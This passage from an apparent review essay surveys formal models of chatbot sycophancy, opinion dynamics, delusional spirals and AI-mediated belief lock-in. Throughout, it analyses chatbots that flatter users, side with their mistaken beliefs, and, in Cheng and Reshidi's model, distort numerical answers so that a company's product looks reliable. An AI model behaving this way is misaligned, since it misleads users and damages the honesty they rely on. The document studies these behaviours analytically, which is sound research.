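Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds whatever the ratings reward. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the chatbot as a learner with a mistaken picture of its raters. The chatbot can agree with the user or correct her, and its payoff is the raters' approval. The chatbot assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent raters who often approve of both.

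Suppose raters approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreeing replies. A learner with accurate estimates of both rates would always correct. But suppose the learner assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it has only ever agreed, it sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it has only ever corrected, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. If it has tried both, it settles on agreement whenever more than 75% of its past replies agreed.

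Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome if raters approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreeing replies. If raters approve of less than half of each, the learner keeps switching between correcting and agreeing. If the learner has an accurate picture, approving of corrections more often than agreement is enough for honesty to be stable. They also report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted regions.

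The trap arises only if raters score replies separately, for example by giving a thumbs-up to a single reply. If they always choose between an agreeing reply and a correction, one wins when the other loses, so the two probabilities do add up to 1 and the learner's picture is accurate. Even with separate ratings, the algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same question. If the group contains both kinds, the corrections score above average and become more frequent. A chatbot that never produces a correction would still keep agreeing, but because it has no corrections to compare with its other replies, not because it holds a false belief about approval.

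The model is therefore most useful as a warning that a chatbot's starting point can affect its later habits. Two chatbots with identical raters could end up behaving differently, so a researcher could not infer the raters' preferences from a chatbot's sycophancy.

### A company that wants its model to look reliable

Sycophancy can also benefit a company when nobody rewards agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises how accurate its chatbot is on some tasks, and a user asks about something else. She doesn't know whether the chatbot is equally accurate there, and the company wants her to believe it is. Before any questions arrive, the company fixes a rule for turning the chatbot's estimates into answers, and the user knows this rule.

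Suppose she asks what her flat will sell for. She expects €500,000, with a standard deviation of €100,000, and the chatbot has both figures. It finds evidence that points to €600,000. An honest chatbot moves from her expectation towards the evidence by a fraction that depends on how precise the evidence is. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, that fraction is 97% for a chatbot as good as advertised and 30% for the one she is using, so their honest answers would be €597,000 and €530,000. An answer close to her expectation is therefore a sign of a weaker chatbot, and the one she is using looks better if it gives a figure higher than its own estimate.

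The company can lose credibility even if nobody checks, because the weaker chatbot's honest answers cluster more closely around what users expect than a better one's would. It loses more when someone does check, because the weaker chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth. With the numbers above, each check of an honest answer lowers the log-odds that the chatbot is as good as advertised by 9.6 on average, about twice the drop from 99% to even odds. Distorting an answer adds to the loss from a check, because a distorted answer tends to be even further from the truth.

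If users check all answers equally often, the company can't affect how many checks it faces, so it only has to weigh making its model look better against the risk of being caught distorting answers. The company always gains more than it loses from a very small exaggeration, so some exaggeration is optimal for it whatever the rate of checking. The table uses Cheng and Reshidi's formula for a chatbot whose own estimate is €530,000.

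| Share of answers that users check | Best answer for the company |
|---|---|
| None | €554,000 |
| A quarter | €536,000 |
| All | €532,000 |

Sycophancy becomes optimal for some answers when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. An answer close to the user's expectation is then less likely to be checked, which can benefit the company more than looking bold. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches her expectation towards a quarter for a very surprising one. The best policy then moves the answer towards her expectation in about 85% of cases and exaggerates when the chatbot's estimate is far from it. An estimate of €530,000 is close enough to her expectation that the chatbot would give her a lower figure.

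Cheng and Reshidi contrast this with the model by Gentzkow and Shapiro described earlier, in which agreeing with the user makes a source look better even without checks. The results differ because Gentzkow and Shapiro's source answers yes or no, whereas Cheng and Reshidi's gives an estimate, and a better source's estimates depart further from the user's expectation. A company with the same motive might therefore do best with a chatbot that agrees with a user that her flat will sell, but exaggerates the difference between its price estimate and hers.

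This model explains distorted answers better than it explains false certainty. The company's rule never reverses the order of the chatbot's estimates, so a user who knew she had the weaker chatbot could infer its estimate from its answer, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's users subtract the slant they expect. She and the company also start from the same, correct prior, so the model does not cover cases like that of Allan Brooks, who came to believe something the company had no reason to think likely.

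The model also takes as given how carefully users check answers. People plausibly check surprising answers more carefully, and Cheng and Reshidi show that this can be rational, for instance if others will blame the user only for mistakes that lead her to depart from the status quo. But the company would have to know how checking varies with surprise and design its training around that. Cheng and Reshidi cite no evidence that any company does.

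### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These models predict distortions in different directions in a chatbot's answers. Training on ratings can increase or reduce agreement, depending on the raters. Concern for reputation leads a chatbot to agree with users on yes-or-no questions, but to exaggerate its estimates unless users check surprising answers more.

Most measurements of sycophancy could not detect exaggeration, because they record only whether the chatbot sided with the user. To detect it, researchers would need to ask questions with numerical answers and compare the chatbot's estimate when it has heard no opinion with its estimate after hearing one. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a project that separates numerical sycophancy, in which the answer moves towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery. A chatbot could flatter a user's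 judgment and still give her an exaggerated figure, and a measure that combined the two kinds of sycophancy would not show this.

Differences between topics only sometimes help distinguish between explanations for why chatbots agree. Cheng and Reshidi cite findings that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, and that they are more sycophantic about opinions than about facts. Both findings fit the reputational model, but they also fit training on ratings, since raters can spot a false sum more easily than a false legal claim. They are also consistent with a chatbot that reasons well, because an expert's opinion is better evidence on a subject the chatbot knows less about.

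Topics the chatbot knows almost nothing about would provide a sharper test. The reputational model predicts that exaggeration replaces sycophancy on these topics, because honest answers would barely differ from what the user already expects and so would reveal how little the chatbot knows. The formula of Shapira and colleagues gives no reason for sycophancy to disappear there. In their formula, training has little effect on questions where the chatbot almost always corrects the user before training, but it can have a large effect where the chatbot might either correct the user or agree.

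A developer could test the role of raters directly by training two otherwise identical chatbots, one on ratings from the people who asked the questions and the other on ratings from independent judges. A difference between the chatbots would confirm that ratings matter, but it wouldn't rule out a reputational motive, because a company that wanted a particular policy would also have to train its chatbot to follow it. Evidence for that motive would have to come from how users check answers. If users started to check all answers equally and later models moved from agreement to exaggeration while the raters stayed the same, the ratings could not explain the change.

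Trends across releases only partly separate the explanations. If each release started from the last and faced the same raters, its odds of agreeing would grow by the same factor every time. At β = 1, a 59% preference for agreement would raise a chatbot's rate of agreement from 10% to 41% in five releases. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend across 102 models, which counts against this version of the explanation but not against training on ratings in general, because developers can start each model afresh or correct for sycophancy once they notice it.

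The reputational model's prediction about the trend in sycophancy depends on which kind of accuracy improves. If advertised accuracy rises while accuracy on the user's topic stays the same, sycophancy eventually becomes more common, but it disappears as accuracy on that topic catches up. Both kinds of accuracy have improved over the years, so a flat trend is compatible with the model. To test the model, researchers would have to compare each chatbot's accuracy on the tasks its maker advertises with its accuracy on the topics where they measure sycophancy.

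## Opinion averaging, echo chambers and tipping points

The users modelled so far mostly weigh a chatbot's replies as evidence. In models of opinion dynamics, people instead move part of the way towards the opinions they hear. Researchers devised these rules to study groups, but they can also be applied to one user and one chatbot. In that case, the simplest rule implies that a chatbot's agreement has no effect on the user.

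### Averaging, anchors and bounded confidence

Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, set out the main rules in a common notation. In the DeGroot model, which dates from 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around her:

new opinion of person i = Σ pᵢⱼ × current opinion of person j

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1, and she may give some weight to herself. If everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, the group usually reaches a consensus.

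The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, adds an anchor in the person's first opinion:

new opinion = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × first opinion

The anchor has weight 1 − λ and never weakens, so disagreement can last forever.

In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to opinions close to their own. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), two groups of researchers proposed this idea independently in 2000. In the version analysed in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a distance r of her own. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version, two people meet at random and, if their opinions are within r of each other, each moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the other. If r is small, the group splits into camps that no longer affect one another.

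*Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) uses the example of a town that may build a tram line. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), Alice is at 1, Bob at 0.6 and Celia at 0.4. DeGroot averaging with equal weights moves Alice to 0.67. Adding an anchor to her initial opinion, with a weight of 0.2, moves her to 0.73 instead. With a confidence range of 0.4, she listens to Bob but ignores Celia, and moving halfway towards Bob takes her to 0.8.

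### One user and one chatbot

Suppose 0 now means undecided and positive numbers mean that the user favours her own theory. A chatbot that repeats her opinion leaves the average unchanged, however often it repeats it. A weighted average always lies within the range of the opinions averaged, so she becomes more extreme only if the chatbot expresses a more extreme opinion than hers.

Suppose, then, that the chatbot overstates her current opinion by a factor g, and that she gives its opinion and her own equal weight. With g = 1.2, her opinion grows by 10% per round and doubles about every seven rounds. If her first opinion also has an anchor weight of 0.2, the rule becomes

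new opinion = 0.8 × (0.5 × current opinion + 0.5 × g × current opinion) + 0.2 × first opinion

The table shows where she ends up.

| Factor g by which the chatbot overstates her opinion | Without an anchor | With an anchor weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (understates it) | falls to 0 | 0.71 times her first opinion |
| 1 (repeats it) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | grows without limit | 1.67 times her first opinion |
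| 1.4 | grows without limit | 5 times her first opinion |
| 1.5 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The anchor therefore limits growth when exaggeration is moderate, but not when it is strong. If k is the anchor weight and w is the share of the remaining weight that she gives the chatbot, growth becomes unlimited once g reaches 1 + k ÷ ((1 − k)w). With k = 0.2, halving w from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this threshold from 1.5 to 2.

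Unlimited growth also requires an unbounded scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, an anchored user who starts at 0.3 and talks to a chatbot with g = 1.5 settles at 0.77, because the chatbot can't express an opinion above 1 and the anchor keeps pulling her back. Log-odds have no upper limit, so on that scale she would approach certainty. Whether she spirals therefore depends on which scale people average on, and the rules don't specify this.

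The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model treats plain agreement as evidence. If she is 60% sure of a claim and the chatbot agrees, she becomes 69% sure, whereas an averaging user stays at 60%. An experiment could distinguish between the two models by having a chatbot repeat people's opinions without exaggerating them or adding new arguments.

Some ways of weighing evidence do amount to averaging. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents that keep a running tally of evidence for and against a claim and gradually forget old entries. Each update of the tally is exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen step, which moves the agent towards the new evidence and back towards its first opinion. If the agent forgets nothing, the pull towards its first opinion disappears. Unlike the naive user, who treats agreement as a further observation in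 favour of the claim, the agent treats a statement of 60% as an estimate to average with its own.

Under averaging, even a compliant chatbot can moderate its user's opinions. Suppose the chatbot starts out undecided and in each round moves 90% of the way towards the user, while she moves 30% of the way towards it. They converge on an opinion 75% as strong as her first one. If two users who lean opposite ways each talk to such a chatbot, the gap between them shrinks by a quarter. Conlon and Schwardmann also found a narrowing in their experiment, but they attribute it to real information in the advice.

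Averaging models of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, produce extremism because the content is more extreme than the user. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues in which a recommender can offer its one user only two articles, one from each extreme of the topic. Choosing articles based on what the user had liked made the user more extreme, and more extreme users engaged more. In an earlier version, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), the user's first opinion also keeps pulling later opinions back toward it. Users with the same first opinion could end up receiving mostly one kind of article or mostly the other, though for some settings one outcome was extremely unlikely.

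Chatbots do overstate what users tell them. In the chat logs described earlier, more than a third of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, which suggests that g was well above 1 in those conversations. But nobody has measured g by comparing the strength of a user's stated opinion with the strength of the opinion in the reply, and praising a user is not quite the same as strengthening her claim.

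Under bounded confidence, a chatbot that agrees with a user is always within her range, but one that bluntly corrects a committed user may be out of range and have no effect. The range also limits flattery. With g = 1.2 and a range of 0.1, an unanchored user stops listening soon after her opinion passes 0.5, because the exaggeration then exceeds 0.1. The rule favours gradual correction. Suppose a user at 0.9 has a range of 0.3 and moves halfway towards any opinion within it. An honest statement of 0.2 would not affect her, but three statements, each 0.3 below her current opinion, would bring her to 0.45, where 0.2 is within range. The chatbot would have to misstate its view until then. Allan Brooks's case is a counterexample to a strict version of this rule, because Gemini's blunt verdict helped him give up his theory.

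### A tipping point in the user's log-odds

The landscape model of Ghosh and colleagues combines exaggeration with a pull towards the user's resting belief. H stands for her log-odds in favour of the false view, so H = 0 means even odds. If she has no built-in preference for either view, her belief changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot's echoing and her liking for flattery, and a is its gain. The second term pulls her back towards even odds, and r sets the strength of that pull. The function sinh H, which equals (eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ) ÷ 2, is close to H when H is small but grows much faster than H when H is large.

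Near even odds, the equation is therefore approximately dH/dt = (a − 2r)H. Any small lean fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. The growth stops when the pull back becomes strong enough to balance it, and she settles at a new level of belief. The table gives that level for r = 0.5, where the tipping point is a = 1.

| Feedback gain a | Belief at which a user who leans towards the falsehood settles |
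|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% |
| 1.2 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10.8 | 99% |

Crossing the tipping point is therefore far from enough to cause a catastrophic spiral as Chandra and colleagues define it. At a = 1.5, well past the tipping point, the user is only 84% sure, and reaching 99% certainty requires a gain almost eleven times the critical value.

A built-in preference for the truth raises the tipping point considerably. Ghosh and colleagues use separate rates for drifting towards the false view (r₁) and back to the true one (r₂). Without a chatbot, the user's belief in the falsehood settles at r₁ ÷ (r₁ + r₂). Suppose the two rates add up to 1. If her belief would settle at 40% instead of 50%, the false attractor appears only when a exceeds about 1.7. If it would settle at 10%, a must exceed about 3.1.

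These results depend on the mathematical form of the two terms. The pull back comes from assuming that the probability held by a user with no preference, left alone, loses a fixed share of its distance from 50% per unit of time. In log-odds, this pull becomes enormous near certainty, which is why 99% is so hard to reach. Ghosh and colleagues simplify the feedback term by assuming, "for mathematical tractability", that the chatbot responds in proportion to H.

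Other equally simple assumptions give different results. If the pull back were also proportional to H, as with a Friedkin-Johnsen anchor at even odds, the tipping point would remain, but beyond it the user would move toward complete certainty. If the chatbot instead pushed her in the direction she leaned, equally hard however slight the lean, there would be no tipping point, because even the weakest flattery would keep her somewhat to one side. This constant push is closer to how the naive Bayesian user responds to agreement, since each agreeing reply adds 0.41 to her log-odds whether she is 60% or 95% sure. If the feedback were proportional to the cube of H, a slight lean would always fade, however strong the flattery, and only users who already leaned far enough would be at risk. So the model shows that a tipping point is possible, but gives no reason to expect one in people.

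The assumptions also determine how well two proposed remedies work. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting her liking for flattery to about zero, which makes a zero and removes the trap by definition. A factual sycophant adds to the feedback if it slants the evidence in proportion to H, because the effective gain is then a plus the slant's strength. At r = 0.5, a user with a gain of 0.8 would be safe with neutral evidence, but not with a slant that added 0.3 and raised the effective gain to 1.1.

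Ghosh and colleagues suggest a test that depends less on these details. The user starts several separate conversations nearly undecided, with a slight lean that varies between them. If the chatbot brings her to opposite conclusions, it is probably responding to the lean, since an honest chatbot should give much the same evidence each time.

### Whether anyone has measured the parameters

Ghosh and colleagues chose their parameters rather than fitting them to data, and the model's time unit doesn't correspond to a number of messages or days. In principle, one could estimate r by observing how quickly people's confidence fades after they stop talking to the chatbot. If it moved halfway back to 50% in a week, r = 0.5 would make one unit of time about ten days. But many beliefs don't fade towards even odds when nobody discusses them, and for those the model's pull towards 50% has no obvious real-world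 counterpart.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They analysed 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people, most of whom came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the log-odds that later messages would also endorse one, and how quickly the effect faded.

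| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (messages by the party influenced) | Average effect over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average effect was that of the chatbots' own earlier messages on their later ones. A version of the model that left out the chatbots' influence on users fitted the data much worse.

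These estimates can't give a value for *a*, because H is a degree of belief, whereas Mehta and colleagues estimated the chance that the next message would endorse a delusion. A user can repeat a claim without becoming surer of it. The model of Ghosh and colleagues also has no term for the chatbot's influence on itself, since its chatbot responds only to the user's current belief. If that influence is as large as it looks, a user who began to doubt would still face a chatbot that kept responding as it had before, as Brooks did when he asked for reality checks.

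The logs also don't show that the influence was causal. A manic episode or a long role-play could make delusional messages from both sides cluster together, which would look like mutual influence. Mehta and colleagues note that the labels contain errors, that the users had unusually severe experiences, and that an experiment to settle the matter would be unethical.

### Friends and teachers

Real users also hear from other people. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) places many users of this kind in a social network. Each has her own feedback from a chatbot, and her log-odds also move towards each friend's in proportion to the difference between them. A few very well-connected people, the "teachers", ignore everyone else and move towards the truth at a constant speed v. The model gives a formula for the time at which the false attractor disappears and the rest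 of the population can follow the teachers.

The paper's main recommendation is to use a few fast teachers instead of many slow ones. It rests on a budget of the form

budget = ω × v

where ω is the share of social connections that lead to teachers. Doubling the teachers' speed therefore costs as much as doubling their reach. Under this budget, fewer and faster teachers are always better if the teachers start out sufficiently convinced of the falsehood themselves. In the limit, the best plan is almost no teachers, moving almost infinitely fast.

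The recommendation reverses if the teachers start out less convinced. For users with no built-in preference, r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, it reverses when the teachers' initial belief in the falsehood is below about 72%, assuming teachers are rare. Teachers who start at even odds should therefore be numerous and slow. This threshold depends on how dense the network is and how strongly people conform, although Ghosh and colleagues describe their optimal strategy as independent of both.

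A different budget also changes the result. Suppose that doubling the teachers' speed uses four times as much of the budget, that the teachers start as deluded as everyone else, and that the combined pull of a user's friends has strength 1. With the same r and a, the best plan then gives teachers about 28% of all connections. Giving them almost none would be the worst plan, because recovery time grows without limit as their share shrinks.

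Speed is so effective in the model because people average log-odds without limit. A teacher who is 99.99% sure of the truth has log-odds about twice as far from zero as one who is 99% sure, and so moves an undecided friend about twice as far. Under bounded confidence, friends would stop listening to a teacher who moved too far ahead of them, which would favour slower teachers.

The formula for the tipping time matched simulations on several kinds of network, but not on networks where a person's friends tend to know each other, as they often do in real life. It also failed when people conformed only weakly. The settings listed for the paper's first simulation (a = 1, r₁ = 0.8, r₂ = 0.4) don't satisfy the paper's own condition for a tipping point. With these settings, users lean towards the falsehood because r₁ is larger than r₂, so the teachers draw them away from it gradually, without having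 to remove a second attractor.

### Echo chambers among rational agents

*Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2018) combines bounded confidence with Bayesian learning. Each simulated agent estimates a number whose true value is 0.5. It starts with five noisy samples, which give it an estimate and a degree of uncertainty. It then receives other agents' honest estimates, but accepts only those that differ from its own by no more than β times its uncertainty. It trusts the accepted estimates completely.

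Her range narrows as she grows more confident. Suppose β is 1 and she estimates 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1, so she accepts estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. If she then hears nine similar estimates and gives each as much weight as her own first estimate, her uncertainty falls to about 0.03, and she accepts only estimates between about 0.67 and 0.73.

Most agents in the simulation moved towards the truth, but some became certain of a wrong value. Larger networks made this more common, because even an agent with an unusual view could find others who shared it. Madsen and colleagues tried two remedies:

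- They made 20% of the agents "Socratic", meaning that these agents exchanged views only with people who thought differently. This reduced the similarity of connected agents by only about 2%, and had no effect when the others were very selective.
- They broadcast the true value to everyone every 5, 10 or 20 rounds. This reduced the number of extreme agents, most of all when the broadcasts were frequent. Early broadcasts worked better than late ones, because agents who had already heard many like-minded estimates gave a new one little weight.

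Madsen and colleagues conclude that echo chambers don't require errors of reasoning, but their agents are rational only in the way the naive chatbot user is. An agent who hears only estimates close to her own should expect them to agree with her, whatever the truth is. She still counts each one as new evidence, because her model of her sources leaves out the filter she applied. The simulation shows that honest people with no wish to deceive themselves can form echo chambers if they make this mistake, but not that people who allow for the filter would.

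Plain agreement could also do harm without making anyone's opinion more extreme. In the model, a chatbot that repeats the agent's estimate leaves it unchanged, as under DeGroot averaging, but reduces her uncertainty and so narrows the range of other views she will consider. If people work this way, a study that measured only how extreme their opinions were would miss the effect.

### Language models in place of people

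Researchers increasingly run such simulations using language models to simulate the people. The agents exchange written arguments instead of numbers, so the researcher doesn't have to specify how an argument changes a mind. But the results then depend on how the language model responds to arguments, which may differ from how people respond.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) tested which classical rules of opinion change describe LLM agents. Groups of 30 agents, each group running on a single Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, debated climate change, vaccines or gun control. Anchoring agents to their first opinions hardly improved the fit, and neither did giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, the same for every agent, reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

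In the Llama groups that discussed vaccines, this pull was strong enough to override the assigned roles. If every agent began at −1, complete opposition, the fitted rule would move them all to about +0.4, on the supportive side. A simulated anti-vaccine user would thus abandon that position for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A study that used such agents as users would probably underestimate the risk of spirals on topics where the model itself leans strongly one way. Probine and colleagues warn against assuming that language models reproduce the mechanisms of human opinion change.

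The results of other simulations also depend heavily on the choice of model. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025) simulated a debate about COVID-19 vaccines in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*. Agents running on ChatGPT split into opposing camps, while those running on Gemini drifted towards agreement. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents how many of their peers disagreed with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Both models switched abruptly rather than shifting smoothly as an averaging rule would. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert do not claim that people behave this way.

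In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied how often agents were connected to others who shared their opinion. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. More contact between agents who disagreed helped opinions converge, as in classical models, but two language models in the same network still produced different patterns.

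Comparing a simulation with real data helps only if the two could have failed to match. Gu and colleagues compared their simulated networks with networks of Twitter users. For tweets about the war in Ukraine, a standard measure of how sharply a network divides into clusters was 0.37 in the real data, 0.38 with Gemini agents and 0.41 with an equation-based model. But the simulations started from real Twitter data, so some of the resemblance was there from the start. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* reviews many such simulations and considers these checks the field's main problem.

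Language-model agents can still help answer questions about language models. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured how faithfully an agent's text conveys its opinion. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while a Llama model shifted them all downwards. In groups that followed DeGroot averaging, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus, whereas anchoring agents to their first opinions kept the error small. This is the same effect as in the two-party calculation with g, except that the distortion comes from real chatbots.

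### Whether one person and a chatbot form an echo chamber

Kataoka and colleagues define an echo chamber as a group whose members hold similar opinions, listen mainly to one another, and don't grow further apart in their opinions. The 2026 report corrects the original paper, in which a coding mistake in the test for the last property made every echo-chamber figure wrong. Five of the six hypotheses were still supported after the correction.

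A user and a sycophantic chatbot easily meet two of these conditions. If the chatbot always repeats the user's opinion, their opinions are similar and can't grow apart, even if she changes her mind completely. Meeting these two conditions is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's compliance than of any effect on her.

It is more informative to ask whether a user listens mainly to the chatbot, which depends on the rest of her life. Brooks, who spent some 14 hours a day with ChatGPT for three weeks, came close to doing so. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice once a week and discusses the answer with friends does not, even if the chatbot flatters her just as much. A company can't tell these two users apart by measuring only its chatbot's replies.

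Comparing a chatbot to a human echo chamber is misleading in one respect. Members of a human group had opinions before they met, so their agreement is at least weak evidence that several people found the view plausible, whereas a chatbot that takes its opinion from the user adds no such evidence. Millions of people also talk to copies of the same few models. If those models have the kind of built-in leaning that Probine and colleagues found, they may pull users who never meet in the same direction, which could draw them out of their private echo chambers or into a shared error.

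## Chatbots retrained on the beliefs of their users

Users of the same chatbot can influence one another without meeting. People consult a chatbot, some of their beliefs change, and they write things that reflect the change. Developers then train the next chatbot on that writing. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this loop from model collapse, in which language models lose information because they are trained on text that earlier models produced. In this loop, people write the text after a chatbot has influenced their beliefs. Two recent formal models of the loop predict that a population can come to agree on something wrong even if the chatbot doesn't flatter its users.

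### An AI that averages everyone's beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to the DeGroot averaging rule. Each person starts with one private, unbiased estimate of an unknown number, and no further information arrives from outside. In each round, people and the AI update as follows:

new belief of person i = (1 − βᵢ) × average belief of the people she listens to + βᵢ × AI's output

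new AI output = ρ × current AI output + (1 − ρ) × Σ αᵢ × current belief of person i

Here βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The training weight αᵢ is how much her beliefs count in the AI's training data, and these weights add up to 1. The AI keeps a share ρ of its old output, so a low ρ means fast retraining. The AI's first output is the weighted average of the private estimates, and in that round people hear only each other.

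Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that shared belief and the plain average of the private estimates, which makes the best use of the available information. The AI improves learning if it narrows this gap.

### Three people and one AI

Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy estimate how many homes in their town stand empty. Ada and Bo each start at 90 and Cy at 30, so the plain average is 70. Ada and Bo each give 95% of their weight to the pair's estimates and 5% to Cy's. Cy gives 80% to her own estimate and 20% to theirs. Without an AI, they converge on 78 rather than 70 because Cy has too little influence, so the learning gap is 8.

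The table shows the consensus after an AI is added, calculated with the exact formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive. People who rely on the AI give it half their weight, and the others ignore it.

| Training weight on Ada and Bo together | Who relies on the AI | Consensus (and gap) with fast retraining, ρ = 0.1 | Consensus (and gap) with slow retraining, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (everyone counts equally) | Ada and Bo | 66.1 (3.9) | 69.2 (0.8) |
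| 67% (everyone counts equally) | Cy | 81.7 (11.7) | 76.1 (6.1) |
| 30% | Ada and Bo | 56.1 (13.9) | 50.2 (19.8) |
| 30% | Cy | 76.8 (6.8) | 59.8 (10.2) |

With equal weights and fast retraining, the AI helps if Ada and Bo use it but does harm if only Cy does. Its output soon follows the majority's beliefs, and Cy moves towards that output before the others have heard much from her. For the AI to help when only Cy uses it, Ada and Bo's combined share of the training weight must be below 36%. When Ada and Bo use it, their share must be above 54%, or the AI overcorrects, so no choice of weights helps in both cases.

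With slow retraining, equal weights help in both patterns of use. The AI's first output came from three independent estimates, and a slowly retrained AI keeps supplying that information as the conversation erodes it. In this example, no choice works for both patterns unless ρ is above about 0.74.

### The general result and its limits

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for a population split into a majority and a minority that each talk mostly among themselves. They look for training weights that would improve learning across a whole range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. A range of such weights exists when ρ is above a threshold, which their proof places at one half or higher, but essentially none exist when ρ is below it.

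What the developer knows matters as much as how fast she retrains the AI. If she knows how segregated the two groups are and how much each relies on the AI, there are always training weights that improve learning, however fast she retrains. But if the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes learning worse, and the harm grows with segregation. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but when people rely on the AI only a little, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

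It is hard to say which side of the threshold real chatbots are on. If a round lasts a day and a company replaces its model every six months, ρ is above 0.99, so updating looks slow. But the threshold could be even higher, and a chatbot that searches the web for recent posts picks up changes in opinion much faster than one that relies on retraining.

This AI gives everybody the same output, whatever they have just said, so it doesn't flatter anyone. Its error comes from counting some people's information too heavily. The consensus is a weighted average of the original estimates, so it can't fall outside their range. Ada, Bo and Cy could agree on 82 empty homes, but not on 500. The model therefore can't produce a case like that of Allan Brooks, who became convinced of something almost nobody believed.

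### One AI for everything, or one for each topic

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global AI, trained on everyone, with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose one group has first-hand information about local health services and the other about local jobs. Each local AI learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. Local AIs then bring people closer to the truth on both topics than they would be without any AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

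This happens because the global AI must use the same training weights for both topics. In the model, people who know nothing about a topic start at 0, and the informed group's average is 1. With shared weights, the population's final beliefs on the two topics always add up to 1, so if it gets 70% of the way to the informed group's average on health, it gets only 30% of the way on jobs. With local AIs, the total is always above 1.

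The advantage comes from learning from the right people on each topic, which a single chatbot could also do. If its developer gave more weight to health workers on health and to employers on jobs, the proof would no longer apply. The result is therefore an argument against weighting people's beliefs the same way on every topic, rather than against having one large model.

### The lock-in hypothesis

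In the model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), people can settle on a false belief even though new evidence arrives in every round. One AI and N − 1 people repeatedly measure an unknown number, with random errors, and each states an estimate and a degree of confidence. We can express confidence as a number of measurements, so someone who has made ten has a confidence of 10.

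In each round, a person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. She treats that estimate as additional independent measurements, whose number is the AI's confidence multiplied by her trust in the AI, λ₂. The AI treats each person's estimate the same way, with trust λ₁. But the AI's estimate already includes hers, so she counts her own measurements twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence, which grows again in the next round.

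Qiu and colleagues prove that this leads to lock-in if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both kinds of trust are 0.2, so the left side is 4. After ten rounds, each person has made ten measurements but has a confidence of about 1,000. After twenty rounds, her confidence is about a million, although all 101 participants have made only 2,020 measurements in total. A new measurement can then hardly change anyone's mind. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the left side is 0.25. Each person's confidence stays below about 1.4 times the number of measurements she has made, and everyone converges on the truth.

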